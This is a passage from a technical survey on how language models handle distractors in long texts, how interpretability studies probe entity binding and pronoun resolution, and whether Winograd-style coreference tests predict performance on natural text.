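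Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested recent models on 50 of the longest conversations that fit within about 180,000 tokens. Deleting three quarters of each conversation from the middle, which usually removes the reply in question, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score by 0.655 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.565. Since scores cannot go below zero, the models must have averaged at least 0.655 and 0.565 on the complete conversations. Both minimums are far above what random choice would produce with many repetitions, but the models could still have made many errors.

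### How many similar passages it takes

MRCR fixes the number of matching candidates, whereas Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the number of distracting passages while keeping text length constant. They took questions from Natural Questions and three other datasets, and placed the passage with the answer among others of 100 to 150 tokens each. Some of these were "hard" passages, which a keyword search returned for the question but did not contain the answer. The rest repeated a filler text about green grass and blue sky, or came from random Wikipedia articles. Hard passages share words with the question but need not contain a candidate of the right type, so many are weaker than a matching distractor.

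With 128,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B answered 87.0% of the Natural Questions items correctly when all the other passages were filler. Its score fell to 78.0% when 3% of those passages were hard, to 72.5% at 10% and to 62.0% at 100%. Raising the share of hard passages from zero to 10% therefore caused 14.5 of the 25 points lost, or 58%. If every hard passage did equal damage, that increase would have caused only 10% of the loss.

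Gao and colleagues explain this with the way language models distribute attention. When a model produces a word, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A simplified version of their formula, for passages of equal length, is:

attention on the right passage = 1 / (1 + *E* × e^(−*a*) + *H* × e^(−*b*))

*E* is the number of easy passages and *H* the number of hard ones. The model computes a raw score for each passage before it turns the scores into weights, and *a* and *b* are the distances by which easy and hard passages fall short of the right one. In the study's illustration the right passage has a raw score of 9, hard passages 8 and easy passages 1, so *a* is 8 and *b* is 1. With 100 distracting passages in total, the formula gives:

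| Hard passages | Attention on the right passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |

Accuracy falls much less than attention does, because a model can still answer correctly with little attention on the right passage. But the formula reproduces the curve's shape, a steep drop followed by a long flat stretch.

Gao and colleagues describe the cause as the proportion of hard passages, but their formula depends on the number of them. One hard passage takes as much attention as about 1,100 easy ones, so adding filler lowers the proportion of hard passages but barely changes the result. A text of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 1,000 passages. If only 3% of them are hard, that is still about 30, as many passages of any kind as a text of 4,000 tokens can hold. Their detailed results can be used to compare texts of different lengths that have similar numbers of hard passages.

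| Length (tokens) | Hard passages | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | None | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| 4,000 | About 30 (all) | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| 32,000 | None | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 32,000 | About 25 (10%) | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| 128,000 | None | 87.0% | 68.0% |
| 128,000 | About 30 (3%) | 78.0% | 51.5% |
| 128,000 | About 1,000 (all) | 62.0% | 32.5% |

About 30 hard passages lowered Llama's accuracy by 6.5 points in the shortest text, where they made up all of it, and by 9 points in the longest, where they made up a thirtieth. The 2.5-point difference could be chance, since each score is based on 200 questions. So the number of hard passages predicts Llama's accuracy much better than their proportion does. Qwen is different because its accuracy also falls by 16.5 points between the shortest and longest texts when there are no hard passages.

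Long-document tests with the same percentage of distractors can contain very different numbers of them. Ten per cent is about three passages in a text of 4,000 tokens and about a hundred in one of 128,000. Both models are small, and larger ones may be better at ignoring distractors.

### Which passages get in the way

The kind of distractor also matters. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) split NoLiMa texts into pieces of about 140 tokens and gave a model the piece containing the needle along with a varying number of other pieces. Pieces that a search system had ranked as relevant to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random pieces. The gap grew with the number of added pieces.

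Both versions were about equally long, so length can't explain the difference. The comparison also mirrors how people use these models, since a search system usually chooses the documents a model reads, and the wrong documents it chooses resemble the right one.

Different search systems return different wrong articles. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced *HaystackCraft*, a benchmark that fills long texts with the highest-ranked wrong articles from searches of the whole of English Wikipedia. Searches by meaning, which return articles close to the question's subject, produced harder distractors for the 15 models tested than keyword searches did. Reordering the search results using Wikipedia's links raised some models' scores by up to 44%, partly because it removed the more harmful distractors from the text.

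A model that searches repeatedly can create its own distractors. One example from Li and colleagues asks which continent contains the country that Luahoko belongs to. A model first has to find that Luahoko is in Tonga and can then search for Tonga's continent. If it settles on the wrong country, its next search returns well-matched articles about that country, and nothing in them reveals the mistake. Li and colleagues found such chains of errors in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the task required several rounds of searching. In general, models did better with one long, noisy text than with several rounds of noisy searching.

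### Does length matter by itself?

Du and colleagues tried to remove distraction altogether. They split ordinary test problems into the information and the question, then put filler between the two. In arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, the information is the story and the question is what to calculate. The filler was first essays, then blank spaces, and finally text that the model could not attend to. In the last version, the model can attend to the same text as in a short prompt, but the question comes much further from the information.

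| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral 7B, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The models could still retrieve the information. In a separate test with essays as filler, Llama repeated 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word from prompts of 30,000 tokens. The distance between the information and the question doesn't fully explain the lower scores either. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before both, so that the question directly followed the information, scores still dropped by as much as 20%.

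A difference in tasks may explain why these losses are larger than those Gao and colleagues found, where the same Llama model lost only two points with 128,000 tokens of repeated filler. Gao and colleagues asked the model to find a fact and state it, while Du and colleagues asked it to add numbers, solve problems or write programs. Length seems to harm this model's ability to use a fact more than its ability to find one. This is a reason to keep the final step simple in a test of reference resolution, since a model asked for the difference between two people's ages may identify both people correctly and then fail on the subtraction.

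The commercial models in the study were much less sensitive to blank spaces. With 30,000 of them, GPT-4o still added every set of numbers correctly but lost 7 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

A simple way to check whether length caused an error is to have the model copy out the relevant information, then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. When Du and colleagues did this at about 26,000 tokens, Mistral's score on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. If a model answers correctly from its own copy but not from the full text, it had found the right passage, so the error was not in resolving the reference.

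Removing passages is a less precise test because it also shortens the text. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with two series of texts that began at 131,000 tokens. The first started with 80% of its tokens in hard passages, which they gradually removed. The second started with 20% in hard passages, and they removed only random passages. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both series until 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard passages was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when the first text had almost no hard passages left and the second had almost nothing else.

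They conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from shorter text. The second series supports this, since accuracy improved while the number of hard passages stayed the same. Another of their experiments is less convincing. They shortened the texts while keeping the proportion of hard passages constant, and attributed the improvement to length. But a text a fifth as long then has only a fifth as many hard passages, which could also explain the improvement.

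Researchers often test the effect of length by cutting out the middle of a text, which may remove the answer. Arjmandi compared this method with one that keeps everything needed to answer the question. One of the benchmarks he used, BABILong, hides short statements about who went where and who carried what in the text of old books. The table shows scores after each method had removed three quarters of the text.

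| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Only book prose removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

The middle cut kept all the necessary statements in fewer than 1% of the items, so the third column mostly reflects missing answers. The two weaker models did better with less prose around the statements, while the two stronger ones scored about the same (last column). Book prose of up to 32,000 tokens evidently no longer hurts the stronger models' performance.

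Distractors may still trouble these models, since Arjmandi's method removed only text that nobody could mistake for the answer. If the question is where Mary is, a statement that John went to the kitchen is a far better distractor than a paragraph from an old book, and his method kept all such statements. His MRCR experiment likewise removed other parts of the conversation but kept every copy of the repeated request and its reply. With the shorter text, Haiku's score rose by 0.198, while Opus's fell by 0.060 and Sonnet's by 0.112. Only Sonnet's drop, which runs against the expectation that shorter text helps, was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

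To measure the effect of the rival replies in MRCR, a researcher could replace them with unrelated replies of the same length. This would keep the conversation's length and the right reply's position the same but leave only one poem about tapirs.

Automatic text selection combines all these effects. Kinderman and colleagues gave Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model, complete NoLiMa texts of 128,000 tokens, and it answered 1.0% of the questions correctly. When they first used the model's internal signals to select the most relevant pieces, it answered 24.83% correctly. The gain may come from shorter text, fewer distractors or both. Selecting more pieces improved accuracy at first, because the needle was more likely to be among them, but eventually reduced it.

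### Near misses, scattered and together

A few distractors that closely resemble the target can make a task harder than many weaker ones do. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked for the one place where five in a row were in alphabetical order. They then added eight near misses, each with two neighbouring strings in the wrong order. The task doesn't test reference resolution, but it isolates the problem of telling one item from others that almost fit.

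| Model, with high reasoning effort | No near misses | Eight, scattered | Eight, next to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

The models could tell a near miss from the right sequence, since they succeeded when all nine sequences were placed together. Scattering the sequences made the search much longer. Most failures came from reaching the limit of 16,000 output tokens, so the near-zero scores describe what the models could do within that limit. Raising the limit helped GPT-5.4, but its scores with near misses stayed below its scores without them.

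The effect was milder with lists of words from real documents. Scattered near misses lowered Opus from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4 at 36%. Near misses placed next to the answer raised Opus from 61% to 93% and GPT-5.4 from 36% to 68%. A cluster of almost-sorted words apparently stands out from the rest of a document and helps the model find the answer.

Writers of distractors for a long document should spread them out. Three sentences about people and opera houses placed side by side in a novel about whaling are easier to find than one would be, so the distractors may raise the score instead of lowering it.

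### True and false claims about novels

Planted sentences differ a little from the text around them. *NoCha*, described in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by using unaltered novels. Readers of 67 recently published novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them. Each pair contains one true claim and one false claim that differ as little as possible. The model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time.

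Paired claims can test whether a reader resolves references correctly. Suppose one claim is that Clara burns the letter because she fears her brother will read it, and the other is that she fears her husband will. Word matching leads to the same scene for both. If that scene mentions only "him", the reader has to work out from earlier chapters who "him" is.

NoCha gives credit only when a model judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of the ten models tested in 2024, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%, which corresponds to judging about 75% of single claims correctly if its errors were independent. No open model did better than chance, although several did well on needle tests. These scores are more than two years old and don't describe current models, but they show that success at finding planted needles revealed little about how well models at the time could read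 a novel.

A wrong answer on NoCha is harder to interpret than one on MRCR or NoLiMa because the model may have confused two characters, missed a chapter or misjudged a motive. Models did much better on pairs they could answer from a single sentence than on pairs that required the whole book.

Pal and colleagues found a similar difference on *NovelQA*, a four-option multiple-choice test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 90.1% of the questions that needed one piece of information and 56.7% of those that needed several. The books were long in both cases, so most of the difficulty came from connecting passages rather than from the amount of text.

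## Checking inside the model how it chose the answer

Two systems can give the same answer to every question in a test but reach them in different ways. Suppose a program has to complete a word pattern. After "dog cat cat, sun moon", the answer is "moon", because the second word repeats. After "dog cat dog, sun moon", it is "sun". One procedure compares the third word with the first two. But if "cat" and "moon" always came second in the training data, the program could instead return the second word of the new group whenever the example ends in a word that usually comes second. This shortcut gets every such item right without comparing any words.

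In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on patterns like these. Accuracy was near its maximum whether the training words had fixed roles or could take either role. They then replaced part of the network's internal state at the third word with the average state for the other pattern. In networks whose training words could take either role, the answer switched to fit the other pattern 98% of the time. In networks trained entirely on words with fixed roles, the answer almost never switched.

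New items can sometimes reveal such a difference. When words swapped roles, networks trained with fixed roles failed if their training vocabulary was small but passed if it was larger.

### Which words should matter

Ray Choudhury and colleagues first described what a careful reader does. The reader interprets the question, finds the words in the passage that refer to the same things, and connects each pronoun with the name it refers to. If the passage introduces Barack Obama and adds "He was born in Hawaii", then "Barack Obama" and "He" should matter for the question "Who was born in Hawaii?" If a question asks which of two films came out earlier, "earlier" should matter.

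They tested five models, four versions of BERT and one of RoBERTa, on altered inputs. One Quoref passage quotes the composer Górecki saying that he had an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person with that aunt. The altered passage makes her the aunt of an invented person, Mike Wazowski, so the answer changes although Górecki's name is still there. The researchers wrote 100 such passages by hand. For comparison questions, they only had to change a word, such as "earlier" to "later". In a harder version, the new word never occurred in the training questions.

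| Model (F1) | Coreference | Altered | Comparison | Altered | Altered, unfamiliar word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that most of the models follow the expected steps for comparison but not for coreference. But the two alterations are not equally demanding, since one changes a single word and the other adds a person and a new pronoun to the passage. The last column also weakens the good result for comparison, because 58.1 is close to the 50 expected from choosing between two films at random.

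The second method was saliency, a score for how much each word affects the model's answer. One way to compute it is occlusion, which hides a word and measures how much the model's score for its answer changes. Another is integrated gradients, which gradually changes the word's representation from a blank to the real word and adds up how sensitive the answer's score is to the word along the way. For questions that a model had answered correctly in both versions, the researchers counted how often the expected words had clearly higher saliency than the others.

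For coreference, occlusion gave RoBERTa-large 69.7% and BERT-small 33.3%. Integrated gradients reversed the order, giving them 33.3% and 83.3%. BERT-small's figures rest on at most 29 questions because it answered no more than that correctly after the alteration. Still, the two methods are meant to measure the same thing, whether a model uses the right words, and they rank the models differently. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients is unreliable here, but also consider that a high score may be a bad sign. BERT-small answered 87% of comparison questions correctly when they contained one of three common words, such as "earlier", and 28% of the rest. It may have given those words a lot of weight because it had learned little else.

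### Which attribute goes with which person

Saliency shows at most which words matter, not what the model does with them. Studies of binding look more closely at one step of reference resolution. Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model asked which city Bob lives in has to connect Bob with Thailand to answer "Bangkok".

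A language model processes text in layers and computes a list of numbers for every token at each layer, called the token's internal state. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a kind of label to these states. If a text links Alice to France and Bob to Thailand, "Alice" and "France" would get one label and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. The model would then answer a question about Alice's country by finding the country that has the same label as "Alice".

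To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels from 500 examples and used it to swap the labels in LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. Swapping only the countries' labels lowered accuracy from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the people's labels as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

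Labels taken from a task about coloured shapes also worked on the capitals task with three people. They gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own labels and 33% for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that the model solved by a different method.

One person can have two attributes of the same type. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, the model cannot tell the two cities apart using only a label for Sean. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid inside the model, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Moving a city's internal state across this grid changed which city the model gave as its answer.

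### Copying one state between two prompts

These experiments use versions of activation patching. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and watches what happens to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with short stories about two people and two drinks. Here is a simplified pair:

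> **First prompt:** Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee. What is in Carla's cup?
>
> **Second prompt:** Carla fills a cup with tea. Bob fills a bottle with water. What is in Carla's cup?

The answers are "coffee" and "tea". The researcher copies the model's state at the last token of the second prompt into the first prompt and lets the model finish.

- If the state holds a position, "the first drink", the answer changes to "beer".
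- If it holds the name "Carla", the answer stays "coffee", because Carla has coffee in the first prompt.
- If it already holds the drink, the answer changes to "tea".

"Beer" is the most informative result because it is the wrong answer to both prompts, so the model can only have got it by applying a position from one story to the other. Llama 3 70B consistently answered "beer" when Prakash and colleagues copied the state from any layer between 34 and 52. When they copied it from layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore identified the drink's position in the order before it retrieved the drink itself.

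### What changes with more candidates

The answer "coffee" is ambiguous in this experiment because the model would also give it if the copied state had no effect. To avoid this ambiguity, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs in which every explanation predicts a different answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the choice of the altered prompt essentially defines the task that patching tests.

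In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers again copied the last token's state from the second prompt into the first.

| What the copied state holds | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The position, second in the list | Jam |
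| The name, Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

Earlier studies had found that position explained the models' behaviour well when the list had two or three people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20. Position still controlled the answer for the first and last places in the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Many of the other answers came from places near the right one, which suggests that the position signal was imprecise there. The name and pointer mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. A simple formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone reached 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all 20 candidates as equally likely.

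On an ordinary question, all three mechanisms lead to the same candidate, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. In a test like MRCR, a miscount leads a model to choose a neighbouring copy, and an imprecise sense of position might do the same.

Small models can lose track of which task belongs to which entity after only a few pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists that assigned a task to each entity and looked for the length at which recall fell halfway from its one-pair level to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list in that part of the study. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for models with newer methods. Success with two candidates is therefore weak evidence about success with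 twenty, at least for models of this size.

### Pronouns with a second person

Binding tasks usually repeat a name exactly, so word matching could solve many of them. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary reference in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day" and a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". When the technician is mentioned again, the model has to choose the pronoun. Binding the pronoun to the technician gives "they", copying the most recent pronoun gives "she", and the stereotype of a technician suggests "he".

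Trinley and colleagues found signs of all three mechanisms (binding, recency and stereotype) inside the models. They fitted a formula combining the three to the answers of ten models, and the similarity between its predictions and the models' actual choices ranged from 0.915 to 0.995. Leaving out binding made little difference, and for two models it improved the fit. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually worsened the fit most. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on those two shortcuts.

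The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it appears. A formula with stereotype alone scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so this measure hardly separates good explanations from poor ones. In the full formula, recency and stereotype each had a separate weight for every pronoun, while binding had only one weight, so the two shortcuts could fit the data more flexibly.

A more direct experiment switched off a single attention head, a component that moves information from one token to another, in Qwen2.5 7B. This head copied recent pronouns, and switching it off raised the model's accuracy on 50 test sentences from 46% to 90%. The model could evidently find the right pronoun, but the shortcut of repeating the latest one often hid this ability.

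### Doubts about what patching finds

Copying only part of the model's internal state can create an effect that the model never produces by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an example where copying one direction within a component changed the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while copying the whole component changed it by 8%. The partial copy had activated a pathway that is normally dormant. Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports a dispute over how common they are.

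This objection applies more strongly to Trinley and colleagues' evidence for three separate mechanisms than to the other studies, because they used a program that searches for the part of the state that best fits each mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole states, and Prakash and colleagues got the same result with whole states and with parts.

It is also uncertain whether models handle natural text in the same way, though there is some evidence that they do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models, and it persisted when they varied the wording of each clause or added moderate amounts of filler between clauses. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the name mechanism weakened and the position signal nearly vanished for most of the first half of the list. The filler also contained no people or objects to track, whereas a novel keeps introducing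 both and refers to them by different names and descriptions. Trinley and colleagues warn that their template sentences may not represent reference "in the wild".

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that large enough models track entities in realistic stories more accurately than people do. But accurate answers don't show how the models track entities, and the mechanisms may differ from those that patching found for lists of drinks.

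### Does tracking by position count as resolving a reference?

A model that answers by the order in which a story introduces people may seem to be using a shortcut. Ray Choudhury and colleagues require a system to rely mainly on information that a competent reader would find relevant, and the order of introduction has nothing to do with whether Carla drinks coffee.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend the opposite view. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't work the way people do. They judge competence by whether the model's procedure is general. By this standard, a model that can add any two numbers with an unfamiliar algorithm is competent at addition, while one that only looks up memorised sums is not.

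Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two uses of position. A model that always returns the second drink ignores the question and fails as soon as the order of the story changes. In the procedure that Prakash and colleagues found, the model uses the question to work out whose drink it needs, and uses position only as an address for fetching it. If Carla moves to the start of the story, the address changes too. Ray Choudhury and colleagues could also accept this procedure, since they allow patterns that people don't use as long as a competent reader would recognise them as valid.

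The two views still differ about long lists. A person who can reread a list of 20 drinks has little trouble identifying the eleventh, so a model that confuses it with the tenth fails Ray Choudhury and colleagues' consistency requirement. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions, so they would first ask whether something else interfered, such as the attention head in Qwen that copied recent pronouns. Patching can show where the procedure breaks down, but researchers would still have to choose between the two definitions.

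It can, however, suggest better test questions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied stories in which people put objects into boxes, remove them and move them around. The models gathered the relevant information only when a question named a box, rather than updating the contents of every box after each sentence, as a reader might. At that point, simple classifiers could read the contents of that box from the model's state with nearly 90% accuracy, but they located the mentioned objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time.

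A classifier may extract information that the model does not use, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses. Tang and colleagues therefore also intervened in the model. They found that it handles removal by marking the object as one not to mention, without tying the mark to a particular box. If someone takes an apple out of one box and later puts it in another, the mark could wrongly keep the model from mentioning the apple. The researchers used this mechanism to predict several kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and the models' answers confirmed the predictions. Cancelling the mark fixed some of the errors.

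## Whether good scores carry over to ordinary text

Winograd schemas are of interest mainly as a sign of how well a system resolves references in news stories, novels and conversations. Researchers have long regarded them as harder than ordinary pronouns, and have tended to assume that a system that handles them can handle the rest. Porada and Jackie Cheung call this the challenge set assumption, a challenge set being a test made up of unusually difficult items. They write it as follows:

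*U*(*θ*, *C*) > *U*(*φ*, *C*) ⟹ *U*(*θ*, *D*) > *U*(*φ*, *D*)

*C* is the challenge set, *D* is another dataset for the same task, *θ* and *φ* are two systems, and *U* is the score of a system on a dataset. The formula means that if one system beats another on the challenge set, it also beats it on other datasets for the same task. The formula concerns only the ranking, so one pair of systems that change places is enough to refute it as a general rule.

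In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) concedes that the formula may oversimplify what researchers believe, but argues that it captures how they commonly infer skill on ordinary cases from success on hard ones.

### Eleven tests in one format

Porada and Cheung tested the assumption by converting eleven datasets to the same form: a passage, a pronoun and two candidates. Five of the datasets consist of items like Winograd schemas. The other six come from natural text, including news, web forums, Wikipedia and English exams.

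In most of the natural datasets, annotators had marked which expressions in a document refer to the same thing. Porada and Cheung turned these annotations into two-choice questions. They took each marked pronoun with its own sentence and the two before it, and kept the item if exactly one other expression in those sentences referred to the same thing as the pronoun. They used that expression as the correct candidate and picked the false one at random from the expressions that referred to something else.

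A false candidate picked at random is often not the same type as the correct answer. One item gives advice about acne: "If you want to wear make-up, use it sparingly". The candidates for "it" are "you" and "make-up", so matching by type is enough to choose correctly. In another item, a wife hides her lover in the closet of "her bedroom", and the gender of "her" rules out the lover.

Other natural items are harder to solve with a shortcut. One lists the people a painter portrayed, including "King Edward VII, Czar Nicholas II of Russia and his wife Alexandra". Both candidates are men who were married to an Alexandra, so neither gender nor historical knowledge helps. Only the structure of the sentence shows that "his" refers to the Czar.

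### Where the ranking held and where it reversed

The first comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without examples, and dcoref, a rule-based Stanford system that works through ten steps, such as matching identical names and checking that gender and number agree. Llama generally beat dcoref on both the Winograd-like items and the natural ones, so the assumption held in this comparison. The exceptions were a set of only 80 problems and one prompt format that gave erratic results.

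The second comparison was between Maverick and Llama 3.1 70B. Maverick was trained on OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated news, conversations and web pages, while Llama had 32 worked examples in its prompt. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a combination of the two systems. The set of 80 problems is missing because it is too small.

| Test | Kind of text | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combination |
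|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Natural | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| OntoGUM | Natural | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| PreCo | Natural | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ARRAU | Natural | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GAP | Natural | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| KnowRef-60K | Altered natural text | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DPR | Constructed | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Winograd schemas, SuperGLUE version | Constructed | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
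| Winograd schemas, original set | Constructed | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WinoGrande, items about people | Constructed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Llama won on all four constructed tests but lost on all five natural ones. It also lost on KnowRef-60K, which Porada and Cheung had grouped with the Winograd-like sets. They suggest that the results on KnowRef resemble those on natural text because its sentences were adapted from natural text.

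Llama scored slightly higher on the ordinary pronouns in OntoGUM and PreCo than on the original Winograd schemas. The ranking reversed mostly because Maverick, which was right about nine times in ten on natural text, did much worse on constructed items.

Maverick also had an advantage on some of the natural tests, because it was trained on OntoNotes, and OntoGUM follows the same annotation guidelines. A version of Maverick trained on PreCo instead scored only 0.71 on OntoNotes, well below Llama. The results on PreCo and GAP are therefore better evidence for the reversal, since the OntoNotes version of Maverick was not trained on either and neither follows the OntoNotes guidelines. Leaked items probably don't explain Llama's success on the constructed tests, because its largest lead was on WinoGrande, for which one public database estimates almost no leakage.

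The combination uses Maverick's answer if Maverick links the pronoun to more than one other expression in the document, and Llama's answer otherwise. It matched or beat the better system on eight of the ten tests, so the two systems must often fail on different items. Maverick seems better with people and things that a text mentions repeatedly, and Llama with those it mentions rarely. Winograd sentences are so short that they usually name each candidate only once.

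### Which noun fits best

Porada and Cheung suggest that Winograd schemas may be relatively easy for language models because a system can solve them by substitution. It puts each candidate in the pronoun's place and chooses the more likely sentence, which is close to what language models learn to do in training.

Substitution works less well on some natural sentences. If "her bedroom" becomes "the wife's bedroom" or "the lover's bedroom", both versions make sense, and the substitution removes the best clue, the word "her". In the sentence about the Czar, both substitutions produce true sentences.

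The study did not test this hypothesis directly, but it did test a related one, that Llama neglects grammatical clues such as gender and number. Winograd schemas are designed so that these clues never determine the answer. Porada and Cheung added statements such as "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to the prompt and measured accuracy on part of ARRAU.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
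| Nothing | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.87 |
| Number | 0.85 |
| Person, organisation or place | 0.86 |
| Distance between the expressions | 0.84 |
| The correct answer | 0.99 |

None of the clues made much difference. Llama may already have had the information, or it may have failed to apply it. The last row doesn't show which, because repeating a stated answer is easier than drawing a conclusion from someone's gender. An improvement was also unlikely to show on ARRAU, where Llama trailed Maverick by only three points. It trailed by 11 points on GAP, but gender cannot help with an item like the one about the Czar.

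### What counts as coreference

Researchers disagree about what coreference is, and Porada calls its definition contested. Two-choice items mostly avoid this problem, but natural text raises it. Dataset builders must decide, for example, whether two mentions of "trees" in general refer to the same thing. In PreCo they can, but in OntoNotes they normally don't. PreCo also links "he" and "the teacher" in a sentence like "he is the teacher", and OntoNotes does not.

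These decisions greatly affect scores. Porada trained the same system, LingMess, once on OntoNotes and once on PreCo, and tested both versions on PreCo. The F1 scores measure how well each version grouped the expressions.

| Expressions in the PreCo test | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| Nouns used in general, such as "trees" | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Nouns that modify another noun | 5.0 | 77.1 |
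| The two sides of "is" | 0.8 | 63.7 |

The first version could connect "he" with "the teacher", but it had learned from OntoNotes not to count such pairs. The version trained on PreCo made the opposite error on OntoNotes, where it marked 1,158 pairs joined by a verb like "is", although the annotators had marked almost none. Both errors came from applying one dataset's annotation guidelines to the other.

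Different definitions can also change which system scores higher. This is a question of convergent validity, the degree to which different measurements of the same thing agree. Porada compared two systems trained on OntoNotes, LingMess and LinkAppend, on five other datasets. LinkAppend scored higher on four, but LingMess led on the fifth, LitBank, by 65.5 to 64.3.

Porada suggests that LingMess may beat LinkAppend on LitBank because LitBank's annotators marked only certain kinds of things, such as people, places and vehicles. LingMess tends to mark fewer expressions than LinkAppend, which lowers its scores elsewhere but may help it on LitBank. Its lead is small, though, and the LitBank test contains only ten documents, so the difference could also be due to chance.

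A third experiment in the thesis casts doubt on rankings within OntoNotes itself. Porada took five systems that had each set a record when published and retrained them with the same underlying language model wherever possible. Most of the improvement of the previous five years disappeared. Among systems of similar size, the oldest, from 2018, did best on kinds of text absent from its training data.

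### Newer models on natural text

The most recent evidence comes from an annual competition in which systems process whole documents in many languages. The systems receive no list of candidates, so they have to find every expression that refers to something mentioned more than once and group these expressions by what they refer to.

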